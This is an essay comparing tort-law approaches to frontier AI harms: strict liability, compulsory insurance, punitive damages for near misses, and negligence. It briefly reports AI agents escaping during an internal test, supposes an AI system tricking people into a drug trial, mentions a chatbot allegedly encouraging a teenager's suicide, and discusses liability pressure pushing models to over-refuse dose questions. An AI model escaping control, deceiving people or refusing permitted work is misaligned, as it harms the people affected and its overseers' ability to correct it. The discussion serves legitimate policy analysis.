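*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes compulsory insurance, with the required cover rising with a model's dangerous abilities. A developer could deploy a model only after persuading an insurer to sell it an affordable policy, or investors to provide enough money to cover the risk. The decision would no longer rest only with people who may be too optimistic about their own system. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, so Weil now wants the requirement to start with internal use or even earlier.

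Some catastrophes are too large for any insurer to cover, so Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses, meaning smaller harms that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and tricks 100 people into taking part. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The court finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which would be awarded as punitive damages, giving each participant another $20 million.

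American courts would resist this. They normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they are reluctant to let those damages greatly exceed compensation. In Weil's example, punitive damages are 200 times compensation, while the dispute in the Tesla appeal is over a limit of three times.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil acknowledges that the proposal also works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, each award has to cover only a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost. A developer that could pay at most $10 billion at a time could then face the full cost of a $10 trillion catastrophe across 1,000 awards. With ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be $100 billion. Weil also concedes, in the comments on his summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating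 AI Risk*, that developers might learn to prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Neither state's bill requires insurance or changes the rules on punitive damages.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that negligence gives a developer facing ruin better incentives than strict liability does. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that could cause $200 billion of damage, and it can choose among three safety programmes. His figures imply these average costs, including the cost of the programme:

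| Safety programme | Price | Remaining risk | Average cost to a developer that is always liable | Average cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

A strictly liable developer that cared only about money would choose the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is best for society. Under a negligence rule, a better programme might also persuade a jury to clear the developer, and Ramakrishnan argues that this gives developers a reason to do more.

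On his own figures, though, the effect is limited. If the basic programme would never satisfy a jury, the developer would pay for the advanced one only if it expected that programme to satisfy a jury more than 60% of the time. It would never pay for the comprehensive programme, which costs twice its expected loss from doing nothing. Compulsory insurance for the full $200 billion would work better, because the premium would roughly match the insurer's expected payout, which would be $2 billion with the basic programme and $200 million with the comprehensive one. But it is doubtful that any insurer would sell that much cover.

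### The case for keeping negligence

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability would discourage useful work. A developer cannot charge for all the good its model does, so if it has to pay for all the harm, it will hold back services that are worth having. For example, users may ask about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm, it would train the model to refuse too often. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only if giving the information was unjustified.

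*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) had raised an earlier version of this worry. Weil answered that strict liability discourages innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits, and that governments can subsidise AI work that benefits people who do not pay for it. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not make the model answer the question about doses, because each answer would still add to the developer's expected liability.

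That reply is convincing if developers must pay for every harm a model contributes to, but less so against the state bills. A pharmacist who accurately explains safe doses is not usually negligent, so under those bills a developer whose model gave the same explanation would not usually be liable either.

The two also disagree about what courts can find negligent. Ramakrishnan rejects Weil's claim that courts cannot find a developer negligent simply for releasing a dangerous system. He cites a British judge, Lord Reid, who wrote in 1951 that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot play it without substantial risk. Pennsylvania's highest court has similarly held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. These cases show that courts can find a whole activity negligent, but Weil's SUV example shows that they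 often decline to, and it is uncertain what they would decide about frontier AI.

Weil also thinks victims will struggle to prove that a skipped safety test would have prevented the harm, because nobody understands the model's inner workings. Ramakrishnan answers that judges often relax this requirement. In 1998, a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

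Under strict liability, victims would not have to connect the harm to a skipped test, but they would still have to show that the developer's model was involved. This can be hard after a cyberattack if the developer let anyone download the model, because it then has no logs of how people used it. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to prefer open release, which is riskier. Under a negligence rule, releasing a model this way without good reason could count against them, which would partly offset the advantage of having no logs.

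Other scholars object to a single rule for all AI. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (Henderson, 2026) observes that an AI-enabled treadmill is much less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) warns that strict liability could duplicate insurance and raise its total cost by more than the extra safety is worth to the people the rule is meant to protect. *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue) nevertheless supports liability without fault for physical injuries, partly because health insurers do not charge people more for using risky AI products, so consumers have little financial reason to avoid them. Weil's proposal is narrower than the one Henderson attacks, since Weil compares only frontier AI to tigers and dynamite.

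### Paying for harm and being blamed for it

If courts accepted Weil's rule, calling a harm an accident would no longer help a frontier developer avoid paying for it. OpenAI would owe Hugging Face compensation even if it proved that nobody intended the attack and that its staff had taken every reasonable precaution.

But critics of the word "accident" want more than compensation. Krueger accuses developers of behaving badly, and a court that applies strict liability does not have to decide whether they did, just as courts applying the English compensation Acts did not have to decide whether employers were at fault. An AI developer could therefore treat damages as a cost of doing business and tell the public that it had paid for an accident.

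Negligence cases also give victims a reason to look for evidence of wrongdoing. Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI's chatbot encouraged the teenager to kill himself and that the company rushed the model to market over the objections of safety researchers. Ramakrishnan expects plaintiffs to keep looking for such evidence even under strict liability, because proof of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages.

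Weil's version of punitive damages would weaken that incentive. He would have courts award them based on the size of the risk, without requiring malice or recklessness. Punitive damages are one of the clearest ways a civil court can condemn a company, and under his proposal a company could owe them without having done anything wrong.

Some scholars think strict liability can express blame. *Just Strict Liability* argues that people wrong others when they hand tasks that call for human care to machines that cannot provide it, even if doing so was reasonable. On this view, a strict liability judgment carries some moral meaning, but it condemns careful and careless developers alike, and so blurs the same distinction that critics say the word "accident" hides. A more practical solution is to allow both strict liability and negligence claims. The Future of Life Institute's model bill leaves negligence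 law in place, so victims could collect compensation without proving fault and still ask a court to find that the developer was careless.

Strict liability is more useful to people who blame competition for AI harms. If three companies each release an unsafe product because the others do, making them all pay for the harm reduces the advantage of recklessness. But the rule works only if a victim can trace the harm to a particular company. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a powerful model, Chinese developers learn from it and begin to catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that injures someone. The victim could sue OpenAI, but Meta would pay nothing for helping create the pressure to rush.
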